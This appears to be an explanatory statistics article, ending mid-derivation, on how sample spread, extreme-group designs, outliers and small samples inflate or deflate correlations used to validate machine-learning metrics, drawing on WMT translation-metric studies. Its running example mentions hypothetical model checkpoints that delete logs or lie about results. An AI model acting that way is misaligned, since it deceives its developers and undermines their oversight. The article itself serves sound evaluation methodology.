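# How extreme-group sampling and small samples inflate claims that a machine-learning metric is predictive

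## What it means to say that a metric predicts an outcome

Machine-learning researchers often want to know something that is slow, expensive or dangerous to observe, such as how a model will behave after release. So they measure something easier and hope that it predicts the outcome they care about. The usual evidence is a correlation, in which the metric and the outcome rise and fall together across some set of models or texts. Such evidence can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the main limitations of current testing that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

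Suppose a laboratory trains language models and saves copies of them, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. It gives every checkpoint a warning score from 0 to 100, which takes a few minutes to compute. Later it measures the checkpoint's rate of misbehaviour, which is the percentage of long, realistic tasks on which the checkpoint does something its developers forbade, such as deleting a log or lying about a result. Across all the checkpoints the laboratory trains, the warning score has a correlation of 0.5 with the later rate of misbehaviour. The laboratory cannot decide from this correlation alone whether to rely on the score when choosing what to release.

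### Terms

The warning score is the *metric*, the easy or early measurement that somebody claims will predict something. The rate of misbehaviour is the *outcome*, the thing to predict. (Psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational measurement, calls these the *predictor* and the *criterion*.) Each checkpoint is a *unit*, the thing that supplies one data point; in other studies the unit is a whole model, a transcript, a neuron or a text. The *target population* is the set of units on which people will use the metric, which may differ from the units on which they tested it. The correlation offered as evidence, here 0.5, is the *validity coefficient*. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, says the ideal way to get one is to test a group of people, take them all on "without regard to the test", and see how they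 perform. The invented laboratory does this by following up every checkpoint it trains, but few real studies can.

"Predicts" can also imply that the metric was measured before the outcome, even when both were measured at the same time. *Psychological Testing and Assessment* uses a separate term, concurrent validity, when the test and criterion are measured at the same time. If the laboratory had measured warning scores and misbehaviour in the same week, a correlation of 0.5 would suggest that the quick test can partly replace the slow one, but it would be little evidence that the scores give advance warning.

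A metric includes the procedure used to measure it. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a crossed evaluation of five AI safety benchmarks in which scores depended on the testing protocol. A laboratory that changes the prompts or the grader behind its warning score therefore has a new metric, and the old 0.5 may not hold for it.

The outcome needs the same scrutiny, because it may combine several distinct tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a psychometric audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, looked for a single tendency to decline harmful requests that would explain models' responses. Several underlying dimensions predicted held-out responses far better than one did. If "misbehaviour" also has several dimensions, a metric that correlates at 0.5 with the total score could be strongly related to lying but unrelated to sabotage.

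### Measures of correlation

The standard measure is Pearson's $r$. Write $x_i$ for the metric and $y_i$ for the outcome of unit $i$, with bars for averages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The numerator is large and positive when units above average on the metric also tend to be above average on the outcome. The denominator divides out the two spreads, so $r$ has no units of measurement and lies between −1 and 1. Because $r$ captures only straight-line association, two variables with a correlation of zero can still be dependent, as Jané notes in the online chapter *Effect Sizes and Artifacts*.

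Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks, so it measures how closely the two orderings agree, regardless of the distances between values. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of units that the metric and the outcome put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For a yes-or-no outcome, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher on the metric than a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

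These measures use different scales, so two papers can report very different numbers for the same relationship. Suppose the warning score and the misbehaviour rate both follow bell curves, with a Pearson correlation of 0.5. Then Spearman's coefficient is about 0.48 and Kendall's tau is 0.33, which means that if two checkpoints are drawn at random, the one with the higher warning score misbehaves more two-thirds of the time. The AUROC for telling the worse-behaved half of the checkpoints from the better-behaved half is about 0.73.

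When an outcome is yes-or-no, Pearson's $r$ also depends on the proportion of cases with each outcome. Psychologists who tested aircrew for the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, and published their methods in 1947, met this problem because flying schools failed very different proportions of their students. The same underlying relation between test and skill, with a correlation of 0.50 on a continuous scale, gave an $r$ of 0.39 in a class where 38 percent failed and 0.31 in a class where 12 percent failed.

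### The line, the scatter and the spread

A correlation summarises a set of data points, two features of which matter for forecasting. The *regression slope* is how much the outcome changes, on average, for each extra point on the metric. The *scatter* is the typical distance of the units from the regression line, which is also the typical error of a forecast.

Let the laboratory's warning scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the misbehaviour rates an average of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A correlation of 0.5 then means a slope of 0.1: a checkpoint that scores 60 will misbehave on about 11 percent of tasks, against 10 percent for one that scores 50. The scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. With $b$ for the slope, $s_x$ for the spread of the metric, $s_y$ for the spread of the outcome and $s_e$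 for the scatter,

$$r = b\,\frac{s_x}{s_y} = \frac{b\,s_x}{\sqrt{b^2 s_x^2 + s_e^2}}$$

In this formula, $r$ depends on the spread of the metric as well as the slope and the scatter. Selecting checkpoints with a wider or narrower spread of scores therefore changes $r$, even if the relation between score and behaviour stays the same.

| Spread of warning scores | Slope | Scatter around the line | Spread of misbehaviour rates | r |
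|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.73 | 1.75 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.73 | 1.80 | 0.28 |
| 10 (all checkpoints) | 0.1 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.73 | 2.65 | 0.76 |

A team that studied only the late checkpoints of one training run might land in the second row. A team that threw in some models trained to misbehave and some unusually well-behaved ones might land in the last, and would have a much more impressive paper. For a checkpoint that scores 60, all four rows give the same forecast with the same margin of error. (A formula from psychometrics converts the $r$ of one row into that of another.)

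Shalizi (2015), in the lecture notes *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions*, uses the squared version of this formula to show that $R^2$ can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with the same line and the same noise. He concludes that nobody should compare it across data sets. He also cites the statistician John Tukey, who wondered in 1954 whether anyone knew when the correlation coefficient was useful, "as opposed to when it is used". Tukey's remark is a little harsh, because within one fixed population $r$ does rank metrics by how well a straight line fitted to each one predicts the outcome. But people like correlations largely because they seem to allow comparison between studies, and those comparisons are their least safe use.

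Overlooking the spread leads to mistakes. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic adults in which abdominal circumference and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. Within the middle band of body mass index, the correlation was weak or missing, and the researchers drew a clinical lesson from the difference. Bland and Altman divided another data set, with an overall correlation of 0.82, into bands in the same way. The correlation was lower in every band, simply because each band contained less variation.

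The opposite mistake is to conclude that a metric is good because a narrow range of values explains its low correlation. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* reports a low correlation between a new sensor and a reference instrument for blood oxygen, and attributes it to a cohort of healthy young adults whose readings after exercise ran only from 96 to 99 percent. This explanation is reasonable, and it means the low correlation doesn't count against the sensor, but evidence in the sensor's favour would have to come from the size of its errors.

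Even when the spread is fixed, data sets with the same $r$ can have scatter plots with different shapes. Allred plots two invented data sets that both have a validity coefficient of 0.65. In one, high scorers on the test always perform well, while low scorers can have any level of performance. In the other, low scorers all perform similarly and high scorers vary. If a warning score followed the first pattern, a laboratory could reject a checkpoint because of a high score but could never clear one because of a low score, and a laboratory deciding what to release mostly needs to clear checkpoints.

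### Reliability and sampling error

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between units rather than from error. The underlying model, classical test theory, treats each observed score as a true score plus an independent random error, according to the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). One way to estimate reliability is to measure the same units twice and correlate the results. Random error in either the metric or the outcome weakens the correlation between them, so a low validity coefficient may reflect poor measurement of a real relationship, as the tutorial chapter *Criterion validity* warns. If the laboratory estimated each misbehaviour rate from only 50 tasks, chance alone would shift a typical rate by about 4 percentage points, twice the real spread between checkpoints, and the correlation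 would fall from 0.5 to about 0.21. Among real outcomes, Army Air Forces psychologists estimated a reliability of 0.63 for air-to-air gunnery scores, but their estimates for bombing error in training had a median of 0.08, in part because where a bomb landed depended on the pilot as much as on the bombardier. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a recent study in which three psychiatrists rated the mental-health safety of language models, and their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Errors that the metric and outcome share inflate $r$ instead, as when the people who label misbehaviour have already seen the warning score. Psychometricians call this criterion contamination.

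*Sampling error* is the difference that arises by chance between the correlation in a sample and the correlation in the population. Jané gives a standard estimate of its typical size, $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n$ units. With a true correlation of 0.5, that is about 0.08 for a hundred checkpoints and 0.25 for ten. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, drew 50 cases from a simulated population with a correlation of 0.40 and got 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.53. More data reduce sampling error but not systematic error, which shifts the correlation in the same direction in every sample. If the true correlation is 0.5, a thousand checkpoints with twice the spread of the target population will yield a very precise but inflated estimate of 0.76.

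### Origins in selection testing

Psychometricians met these problems early because employers and universities observe later performance only for the applicants they accept, and they accept them partly on the test. *Paradigm Shift* (Shields, Hanser and Campbell) traces the research tradition to 1906, when Hugo Münsterberg correlated a test of psychomotor ability with the job performance of Boston streetcar operators. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) analyzes how selecting applicants affects such a correlation. A test that correlates 0.50 with performance among all applicants correlates 0.33 among the top half of scorers and 0.23 among the top tenth. If the relation is linear, selection on the test does not change the regression line.

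*John C. Flanagan's Contributions Within and Beyond I-O Psychology* (Cucina and Bowling, 2016) describes how the Army Air Forces sent 1,143 enlistees to pilot training whatever their test results, though it would normally have turned away 42 percent of them. Among the 1,036 men for whom the Army Air Forces report gives validity figures, the combined aptitude score correlated 0.64 with the training outcome. Among the 136 who would have met the strict admission standards used at the end of the war, the correlation was 0.18. The second figure is uncertain because the group is small, as the report acknowledges, but anyone who had seen results only for men who met those standards might well have discarded a good test.

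Like the employer, a laboratory that shelves every checkpoint with a high warning score never learns how those checkpoints would have behaved in use. Machine-learning researchers can also assemble whatever sample they like, including models built to be extreme, which employers mostly cannot do. Their correlations can therefore be too high as easily as too low.

### Questions for a reported correlation

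1. How does the spread of the sample compare with the spread of the target population?
2. Did the researchers keep only high and low scorers and drop the middle?
3. How many units stand behind the figure, and how many other metrics did the researchers try first?
4. Are the units independent of one another, or do they come from a few families of related models? Does the correlation survive inside each family?
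5. If the metric grades explanations of neurons or other internal features, which inputs went into the grade?
6. If the authors corrected the correlation for spread or noise, which figures did they put into the correction, and from what population?
7. How much better would the choices made with the metric be than the choices made without it?
8. Does the write-up of an alignment evaluation disclose enough, starting with a scatter plot and the rule for choosing units, for an outsider to answer the other questions?

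## How the spread of the sample changes a correlation

In the invented laboratory, $r$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.76 across four samples with the same slope and the same scatter. One formula gives all four values from the correlation in the target population, ρ, and the *spread ratio* $u$, which is the standard deviation of the metric in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the target population. A ratio below 1, called *range restriction*, lowers the correlation, and a ratio above 1, called *range enhancement*, raises it.

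### The range formula

The derivation assumes that the sample and the target population share the same slope $b$ and the same scatter $s_e$. Write $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ for the spreads of metric and outcome in the target population. There the slope is $b = \rho\sigma_y/\sigma_x$. The line accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the variance of the outcome and the scatter makes up the rest, so $s_e^2 = (1-\rho^2)\sigma_y^2$. In the sample the metric has a spread of $u\sigma_x$. Putting these into the earlier expression for $r$ gives

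$$r = \frac{b\,u\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2u^2\sigma_x^2 + s_e^2}} = \frac{u\rho\,\sigma_y}{\sqrt{u^2\rho^2\sigma_y^2 + (1-\rho^2)\sigma_y^2}} = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1+(u^2-1)\rho^2}}$$

If the metric follows a bell curve and a team studies only the top quarter of scorers, $u$, the ratio of the sample's standard deviation to the population's, is about 0.49. A true correlation of 0.5 then falls to about 0.27 in the sample. If the team instead chooses a sample with twice the population's standard deviation, the correlation rises to about 0.76.

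| Correlation in the target population | Top quarter only (u = 0.49) | Spread doubled (u = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The formula is easier to remember in another form:

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = u\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

Each side is the ratio of the spread explained by the line to the scatter around it, and widening the sample multiplies that ratio by $u$. If a metric has no linear relation to the outcome, its correlation therefore stays at zero however wide the sample is. A very wide sample pushes the correlation of every metric with a positive slope towards 1, so good and mediocre metrics look alike. For example, two metrics that correlate 0.5 and 0.8 with the outcome in the target population would correlate 0.87 and 0.97 in a sample with three times the spread.

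Real data can break both assumptions. A metric might separate broken models from working ones but be useless for ranking the working ones. The slope would then be steep at one end of the range and flat elsewhere, and the formula's answer would be too high or too low. Only data from the range of interest would reveal the error.

### Selecting on the outcome

Researchers often choose units by their outcome, for instance when they collect models already known to misbehave. Pearson's $r$ treats its two variables alike, so the same formula applies, with $u$ now standing for the spread ratio of the outcome. (The assumptions switch sides too: the average metric score must rise in a straight line with the outcome, with constant scatter around that line.)

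The slope that people use for forecasting does not survive this kind of selection. Choosing units by outcome multiplies the variance of the outcome by $u^2$, and the covariance of the two variables by $u^2$ as well, but it multiplies the variance of the metric only by $1+(u^2-1)\rho^2$. The fitted slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the metric, so it becomes

$$b_{\text{sample}} = b\,\frac{u^2}{1+(u^2-1)\rho^2}$$

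With ρ = 0.5, selecting a sample that doubles the spread of the outcome multiplies the slope by 2.3, while keeping only the top quarter of outcomes shrinks it to 0.3 of its true value. Suppose a laboratory team chose checkpoints that doubled the spread of misbehaviour rates but kept the average at 10 percent. The team would fit a slope of 0.23 instead of 0.1, and would forecast 12.3 percent misbehaviour instead of 11 for a checkpoint that scores 60. Choosing checkpoints to double the spread of the warning score instead would have inflated $r$ just as much without distorting the forecasts.

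### Machine translation at WMT 2019

The best-documented case in machine learning comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Research groups enter translation systems, human annotators rate the output, and the organisers test how well automatic metrics agree with those ratings. The unit is a translation system, the outcome is its average human rating, and for years the validity coefficient was Pearson's $r$ across the systems for one language pair.

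*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei et al., 2019) covered 233 translation systems in 18 language pairs, with 10 to 22 systems per pair. Annotators rated translations on a continuous 100-point scale, and the organisers standardised each annotator's ratings before averaging them. Many metrics correlated above 0.9 with these ratings. One was BLEU, which dates from 2002 and was still the field's standard metric. It counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation.

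The organisers then recomputed the correlations on only the best $N$ systems, for smaller and smaller $N$. For English–German, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.969 with all 22 systems to below 0.5 with the top ten, and was negative with the top six or four. Correlations for the standard metrics clearly fell in seven of the 18 language pairs. Ma and colleagues concluded that if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was "no longer a reliable metric for judging our best systems". That would be a serious problem, because developers of translation systems mostly compare strong systems with one another.

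### Why the correlation fell among the top systems

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-analysed the same data and doubted this reading. If metrics failed on strong systems, they argued, the correlation should decline wherever translation had come close to human quality, as it had for four language pairs in 2019. Of these, the correlation fell for German–English and English–German, stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality. The organisers had listed English–Czech, English–Gujarati and Kazakh–English among the other pairs without a strong decline.

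Their rival explanation was that Pearson's $r$ is unstable in small samples, especially when the systems are close in quality. In the top-$N$ plots, the number of systems shrinks as their quality rises, so the plots cannot separate the two effects. To keep the number constant, Mathur and colleagues sorted the systems by human rating and slid a window of four or eight systems along the list, from worst to best. With four systems, the correlations varied widely. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 for the top four, which include three of the same systems. ESIM, a trained neural metric, showed the opposite pattern. Larger windows gave steadier values, and across language pairs the correlation showed no consistent trend with the quality of the systems.

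The sliding window holds the number of systems constant but not their spread. Neighbours in a ranking are close together wherever the window sits, so the range formula predicts weak correlations at the bottom and in the middle of the list as well as at the top. Because each window contains few systems, the measured correlations also vary by chance around those weak values. Together the two effects can produce the pattern in English–German even if BLEU is no worse at judging strong systems than weak ones. This doesn't show that BLEU judges both equally well, and Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per pair were too few to decide. The rise for English–Chinese is harder to explain with a constant slope and scatter, though with only 12 systems it could easily be chance.

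Noise in the human ratings also matters more when systems are close in quality. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, used WMT data from 2016 to 2019 and found that when two systems differ little, some metrics identify the better one more reliably than a small sample of human judgements does. So when BLEU and the annotators disagree about the top four systems, the error may come from the human ratings.

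### Outliers

A single outlier can account for most of the spread in a sample. Among the 22 English–German systems, en-de-task was far worse than the rest, and Online-X was also well below them. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 systems at random. Whenever the draw included en-de-task, every metric correlated above 0.97 with the human ratings. When it included neither outlier, the correlations varied much more from draw to draw, and the neural metrics usually did much better than BLEU.

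To find outliers without relying on the eye, they used a rule based on the *median absolute deviation* (MAD). For systems with human scores $s$:

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\big(|s-\text{median}(s)|\big), \qquad z = \frac{s-\text{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

They removed any system whose $z$ was above 2.5 or below −2.5. (The factor of 1.483 makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve.) The more familiar rule, which counts standard deviations from the mean, works badly here because an outlier pulls the mean toward it and inflates the standard deviation. For example, if seven systems score −1.8, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the lowest is only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, so a cutoff of 2.5 would keep it. Its robust $z$ is −6.4, so the robust rule removes it.

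The rule uses only human scores because removing systems based on a scatter plot of metric against rating could delete evidence against the metric. A system that lies far from the others on that plot may be one that the metric scored very inaccurately.

The table gives some of their Pearson correlations before and after removing outliers. The metric YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text, without a human reference.

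| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| Chinese–English | 15 → 13 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.94 → 0.62 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 → 10 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.44 → 0.35 |
| English–Russian | 12 → 11 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.99 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
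| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

For English–German, the range formula explains most of the fall in correlation for metrics that use a reference. It gives the falls that Mathur and colleagues tabulated for BLEU, ESIM and three others if the two outliers had widened the spread of human scores by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.2. This factor is similar for all five metrics, which suggests a common cause. The outliers had also hidden differences between metrics. BLEU's correlation was only 0.02 below ESIM's with the outliers included, but 0.12 below without them.

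YiSi-2 does not fit the formula at all. Its correlation with human ratings was −0.01 among 20 systems, so under the formula it should have stayed near zero however far the range was stretched, yet adding two more systems raised it to 0.92. YiSi-2 correctly gave en-de-task a low score, but its scores were otherwise unrelated to the human ratings. It could have helped someone detect broken translation systems but not choose between working ones, and the 0.92 correlation alone does not distinguish between these uses.

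Outliers can also lower a correlation. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored a poor system too high, so removing it raised their correlations. In English–Russian, the same kind of error gave YiSi-2 a strongly negative correlation. Mathur and colleagues therefore thought it unwise to report only the correlation without outliers. Whether an extreme unit belongs in the sample depends on the target population. If users of the metric will meet broken systems, en-de-task is a legitimate data point, although one such system in 22 is weak evidence of how the metric scores broken systems in general.

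The implementation of a metric can also matter. The BLEU figures in the table come from sacreBLEU, a standardised implementation. The correlation for another BLEU implementation fell from 0.92 to 0.42 on the same English–German systems, which left it at about half of sacreBLEU's remaining correlation.

BLEU's longer history shows a similar dependence on the sample. Mathur and colleagues cite a review by Ehud Reiter, which found that BLEU's correlation with human ratings for English and German changed every year between 2006 and 2016, while BLEU itself hardly changed. They suggest that the correlations were low up to 2012 because the sample included strong rule-based systems, whose translations people liked but BLEU scored poorly. By 2016, it included few such systems. The kind of system in the sample changed as well as the spread, and this also changed how BLEU related to human ratings.

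Developers usually need to know whether a gain on the metric means a better system, not how well the metric correlates with quality across a whole field of systems. Mathur and colleagues therefore also compared all 1,362 pairs of systems that translated between the same two languages. Where BLEU scores differed significantly but by less than 3 points, annotators found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even with a gap of 3 to 5 points, the two systems were of similar quality in about a quarter of the pairs. Published papers at the time mostly claimed improvements of 1 or 2 points.

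### What WMT does now

WMT has stopped using Pearson's $r$ to compare metrics across systems. It switched to pairwise accuracy in 2021, the share of pairs of systems that the metric puts in the same order as the annotators, and in 2024 to a refinement called *soft pairwise accuracy*. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, kept this measure and cited the 2020 re-analysis for the danger from outliers. For each pair of systems, a permutation test turns the human ratings into a p-value for the claim that one system is better, and does the same with the metric's scores. With $p^H$ and $p^M$ for the two p-values and $K$ systems,

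$$\text{SPA} = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|p^{H}_{ij}-p^{M}_{ij}\right|$$

The penalty is small when a metric does not clearly separate two systems that the annotators could not separate either, and large when the metric strongly favors the wrong system.

The practice has spread. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* (2026), part of an annual conference on spoken-language translation, uses soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems. *TQLite* (2026), which presents a fast model for rating translations, reports only pairwise accuracies, not correlations, because of outliers and small samples. WMT (2026) says in its call for entries that it will rank score predictions by their "correlations" with human scores, but the 2025 organisers used the same word and then computed soft pairwise accuracy.

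Counting pairs limits how much one system can affect the result. In a field of 22, each system takes part in 21 of 231 pairs, or 9 percent, however bad it is. But the measure still depends on the spread, because almost any metric can order two systems that are far apart, and a wide field contains many such pairs. In 2025 the WMT organisers chose around 20 systems per language pair to cover a wide range of quality. They also had annotators rate only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. Both choices are sensible ways to get clear rankings on a limited budget. But a developer comparing two strong systems on ordinary text should expect a metric to agree with annotators less often than its WMT score suggests.

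The choice of systems still changes which metrics look good. When Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems optimised for automatic metrics, the score for the metric COMET-22 rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while the score for the entry UvA-MT fell from 0.47 to 0.37.

Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain one way in which this happens. Human ratings at WMT often combine errors of adequacy, where the translation fails to convey the meaning of the source, with errors of fluency, where it reads badly. Whichever of the two varies more across the chosen systems dominates the overall human ranking, and metrics sensitive to it come out on top. They measure the balance by

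$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_f$ are the spreads of the adequacy and fluency scores. If adequacy has three times the standard deviation of fluency, β is 0.9. They also prove that β equals the balance between the average squared gaps in adequacy and in fluency over all pairs of systems. So a measure built on pairs doesn't escape the spread of the sample. Two laboratories could rate the same metrics with the same human protocol and crown different winners because one had systems that varied in accuracy and the other had systems that varied in style.

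Their remedy is to weight the systems unequally, but as close to equally as possible, so that β reaches a chosen value. They prefer this to an earlier proposal to add synthetic systems because reweighting uses only real ones. Someone still has to choose the target value, since the true distribution of translation systems is unknown. They therefore argue that the balance should be decided explicitly instead of depending on which systems happened to enter the competition.

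### Speech and image quality

Each language pair in the WMT data has too few systems to fully separate the effect of a narrow range from that of a small sample. In *Beyond Correlation*, Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024) used larger sets from audio research to test PESQ and ViSQOL, two metrics that predict how listeners will rate degraded speech. Their three databases had between 176 and 384 recordings each, and the outcome was the average of listeners' ratings on a five-point scale. Over the full range, the Pearson correlations were between 0.75 and 0.90.

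They then split each database by the listeners' ratings, first into halves and then into quarters, and recomputed the correlations in the top and bottom groups. Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients all differed substantially from their full-range values. PESQ had a correlation of 0.84 across a full database of speech codecs. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the range formula alone would predict about 0.61 in the top quarter. SSIM, an image-quality metric, showed the same pattern on compressed photographs.

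The drop is unlikely to be due to the smaller sample size of a quarter of a database. When they drew random subsets of different sizes in another experiment, the Pearson correlation varied more in small subsets, but its average stayed close to the full value. Unlike random selection, selecting recordings by quality shifts the estimate instead of only making it noisier.

Ragano and colleagues also simulated 1,000 points with a correlation of 0.80 and split them into three bands with equal numbers of points. For bell-shaped data, the range formula gives a correlation of about 0.58 within the top and bottom thirds and 0.31 within the middle third, because the middle third spans a much narrower interval.

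The constrained concordance index, proposed as a replacement for correlation, is the share of pairs that a metric puts in the right order, counting only pairs whose 95 percent confidence intervals for the listeners' average rating do not overlap. PESQ scores 0.96 on the codec database, so it orders 96 percent of these pairs correctly. The index was much more stable than the correlations when the range was restricted, partly because it leaves out the hard comparisons. An engineer who wants to know whether a codec is slightly better than its predecessor needs those close pairs, and should collect enough ratings to separate them. The index is a sensible way to avoid penalizing a metric for noise in the ratings, but it is little use for judging how well the metric makes fine distinctions.

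### Recomputing the correlation where the metric will be used

The remedy for a mismatch in range is to recompute $r$ over the range in which people will rely on the metric, and to compare it with $r$ in random subsets of the same size from the full sample. Suppose the laboratory has followed up 200 checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.5, and would only consider releasing the 50 with the lowest warning scores. It computes $r$ among those 50, then draws 50 checkpoints at random from the 200, a thousand times, and computes $r$ for each draw. Most of the random draws will give values between 0.3 and 0.7. If the 50 candidates give 0.27, as the range formula predicts, the laboratory can be fairly confident that the narrower range lowered the correlation, rather than the smaller number of checkpoints. With ten candidates, the random draws would vary too widely for the comparison to separate the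 two explanations.

Where possible, candidates should be selected by a cutoff on the metric, because that is how people will use it and because selecting on the metric does not change the slope. The laboratory should therefore also fit the line to the candidates alone. If the slope is still near 0.1 and the scatter near 1.73 percentage points, the metric works as it did before and there is less variation to predict. A slope near zero would suggest that the metric is like YiSi-2, whose correlation comes from cases that nobody would have released anyway. Even with 50 checkpoints, a slope of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a moderate change in slope would be hard to detect.

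Anyone who reports a correlation should also report the standard deviations of the metric and the outcome, for both the full sample and the range of use, and the number of units in each. A reader with a different population can then calculate $u$ and see roughly what correlation to expect there. Correcting for a range effect by formula requires further assumptions, which the section on corrections covers. If a few extreme units account for much of the spread, the report should give the correlation with and without them and state the rule used to identify them. For the English–German systems, that would have meant reporting 0.92 with the extreme systems and −0.01 without them.

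## Studies that compare only high and low scorers

A sample can also be too spread out because researchers left out the middle scorers. In an *extreme-group design*, they measure the metric on many units but study the outcome only in the high and low scorers. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) cites an early case from 1900. The French psychologist Alfred Binet picked the five children who seemed most intelligent and the six who seemed least intelligent from a class of 32, and compared the two groups on tests such as reaction time and memory for digits.

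The design suits a metric that is cheap and an outcome that is expensive, as Fowler (1992) explains in *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed*. The invented laboratory is in that position, and it might well follow up only the top and bottom tenths of its checkpoints. It would then find a correlation of about 0.72 instead of 0.5. (Alignment researchers do something similar when they compare deliberately misaligned test models with ordinary ones, as do interpretability researchers who test an explanation of a neuron on the texts that activate it most.)

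### How much the two tails widen the spread

Suppose the metric follows a bell curve, and let $z$ be a unit's score in standard deviations from the average. The researchers keep the fraction $p$ of units above a cut-off $c$ and the same fraction below $-c$. Write φ for the height of the standard normal curve. The two tails mirror each other, so the kept sample has an average of zero, and its variance is the average of $z^2$ over the upper tail. Integration by parts, using $\varphi'(z) = -z\varphi(z)$, gives

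$$u^2 = \frac{1}{p}\int_c^\infty z^2\varphi(z)\,dz = \frac{c\,\varphi(c) + p}{p} = 1 + \frac{c\,\varphi(c)}{p}$$

For the outer quarters, $c$ is 0.67 and the variance is 1.86 times that of the population. For the outer tenths, $c$ is 1.28 and the variance is 3.25 times as large. Putting $u$ into the range formula gives the correlation that the study will find on average:

| Units kept | Spread ratio u | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
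|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer thirds | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Outer quarters | 1.36 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Outer tenths | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

A metric that explains 9 percent of the variance in the outcome (ρ = 0.3) seems to explain 24 percent when the study keeps only the highest and lowest tenths of scorers. Preacher and colleagues found the same inflation in simulations, using 1,000 data sets for each of 51 true correlations. The inflation was small when the true correlation was near 0 or 1 and largest in between, where most disputed validity coefficients lie.

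### More evidence from each measurement

The factor that inflates the correlation also makes the design efficient. The usual test of whether a correlation differs from zero uses

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

and widening the sample multiplies $r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ by $u$. To get the same $t$ from a random sample, a researcher would need about $u^2$ times as many units. A hundred checkpoints from the outer quarters are therefore worth about 186 random ones for this purpose, and a hundred from the outer tenths are worth about 325.

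Preacher and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples for each of many combinations of correlation and sample size to check the gain in *power*, the chance that a test detects a relation that exists. More extreme selection gave more power, especially in small samples. For example, with 60 measured units and a true correlation of 0.3, a one-tailed test at the 5 percent level detects the correlation about three times in four when the units are chosen at random and more than nine times in ten when they come from the top and bottom quarters. When the true correlation was zero, the test gave false alarms at about its nominal rate, so the extra power does not come from a more lenient test.

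Those figures hold the number of outcome measurements fixed and let the researchers score as many units as they like. A laboratory with a fixed pool of $N$ scored checkpoints faces a different choice, because more extreme groups are also smaller. Feldt (1961), in *The use of extreme groups*, found the best cut-off for researchers who compare the average outcomes of the two groups. In standard units, the expected difference between those averages is $2\rho\varphi(c)/p$. For a weak correlation its standard error is about $\sqrt{2/(pN)}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

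$$\rho\,\varphi(c)\sqrt{\frac{2N}{p}}$$

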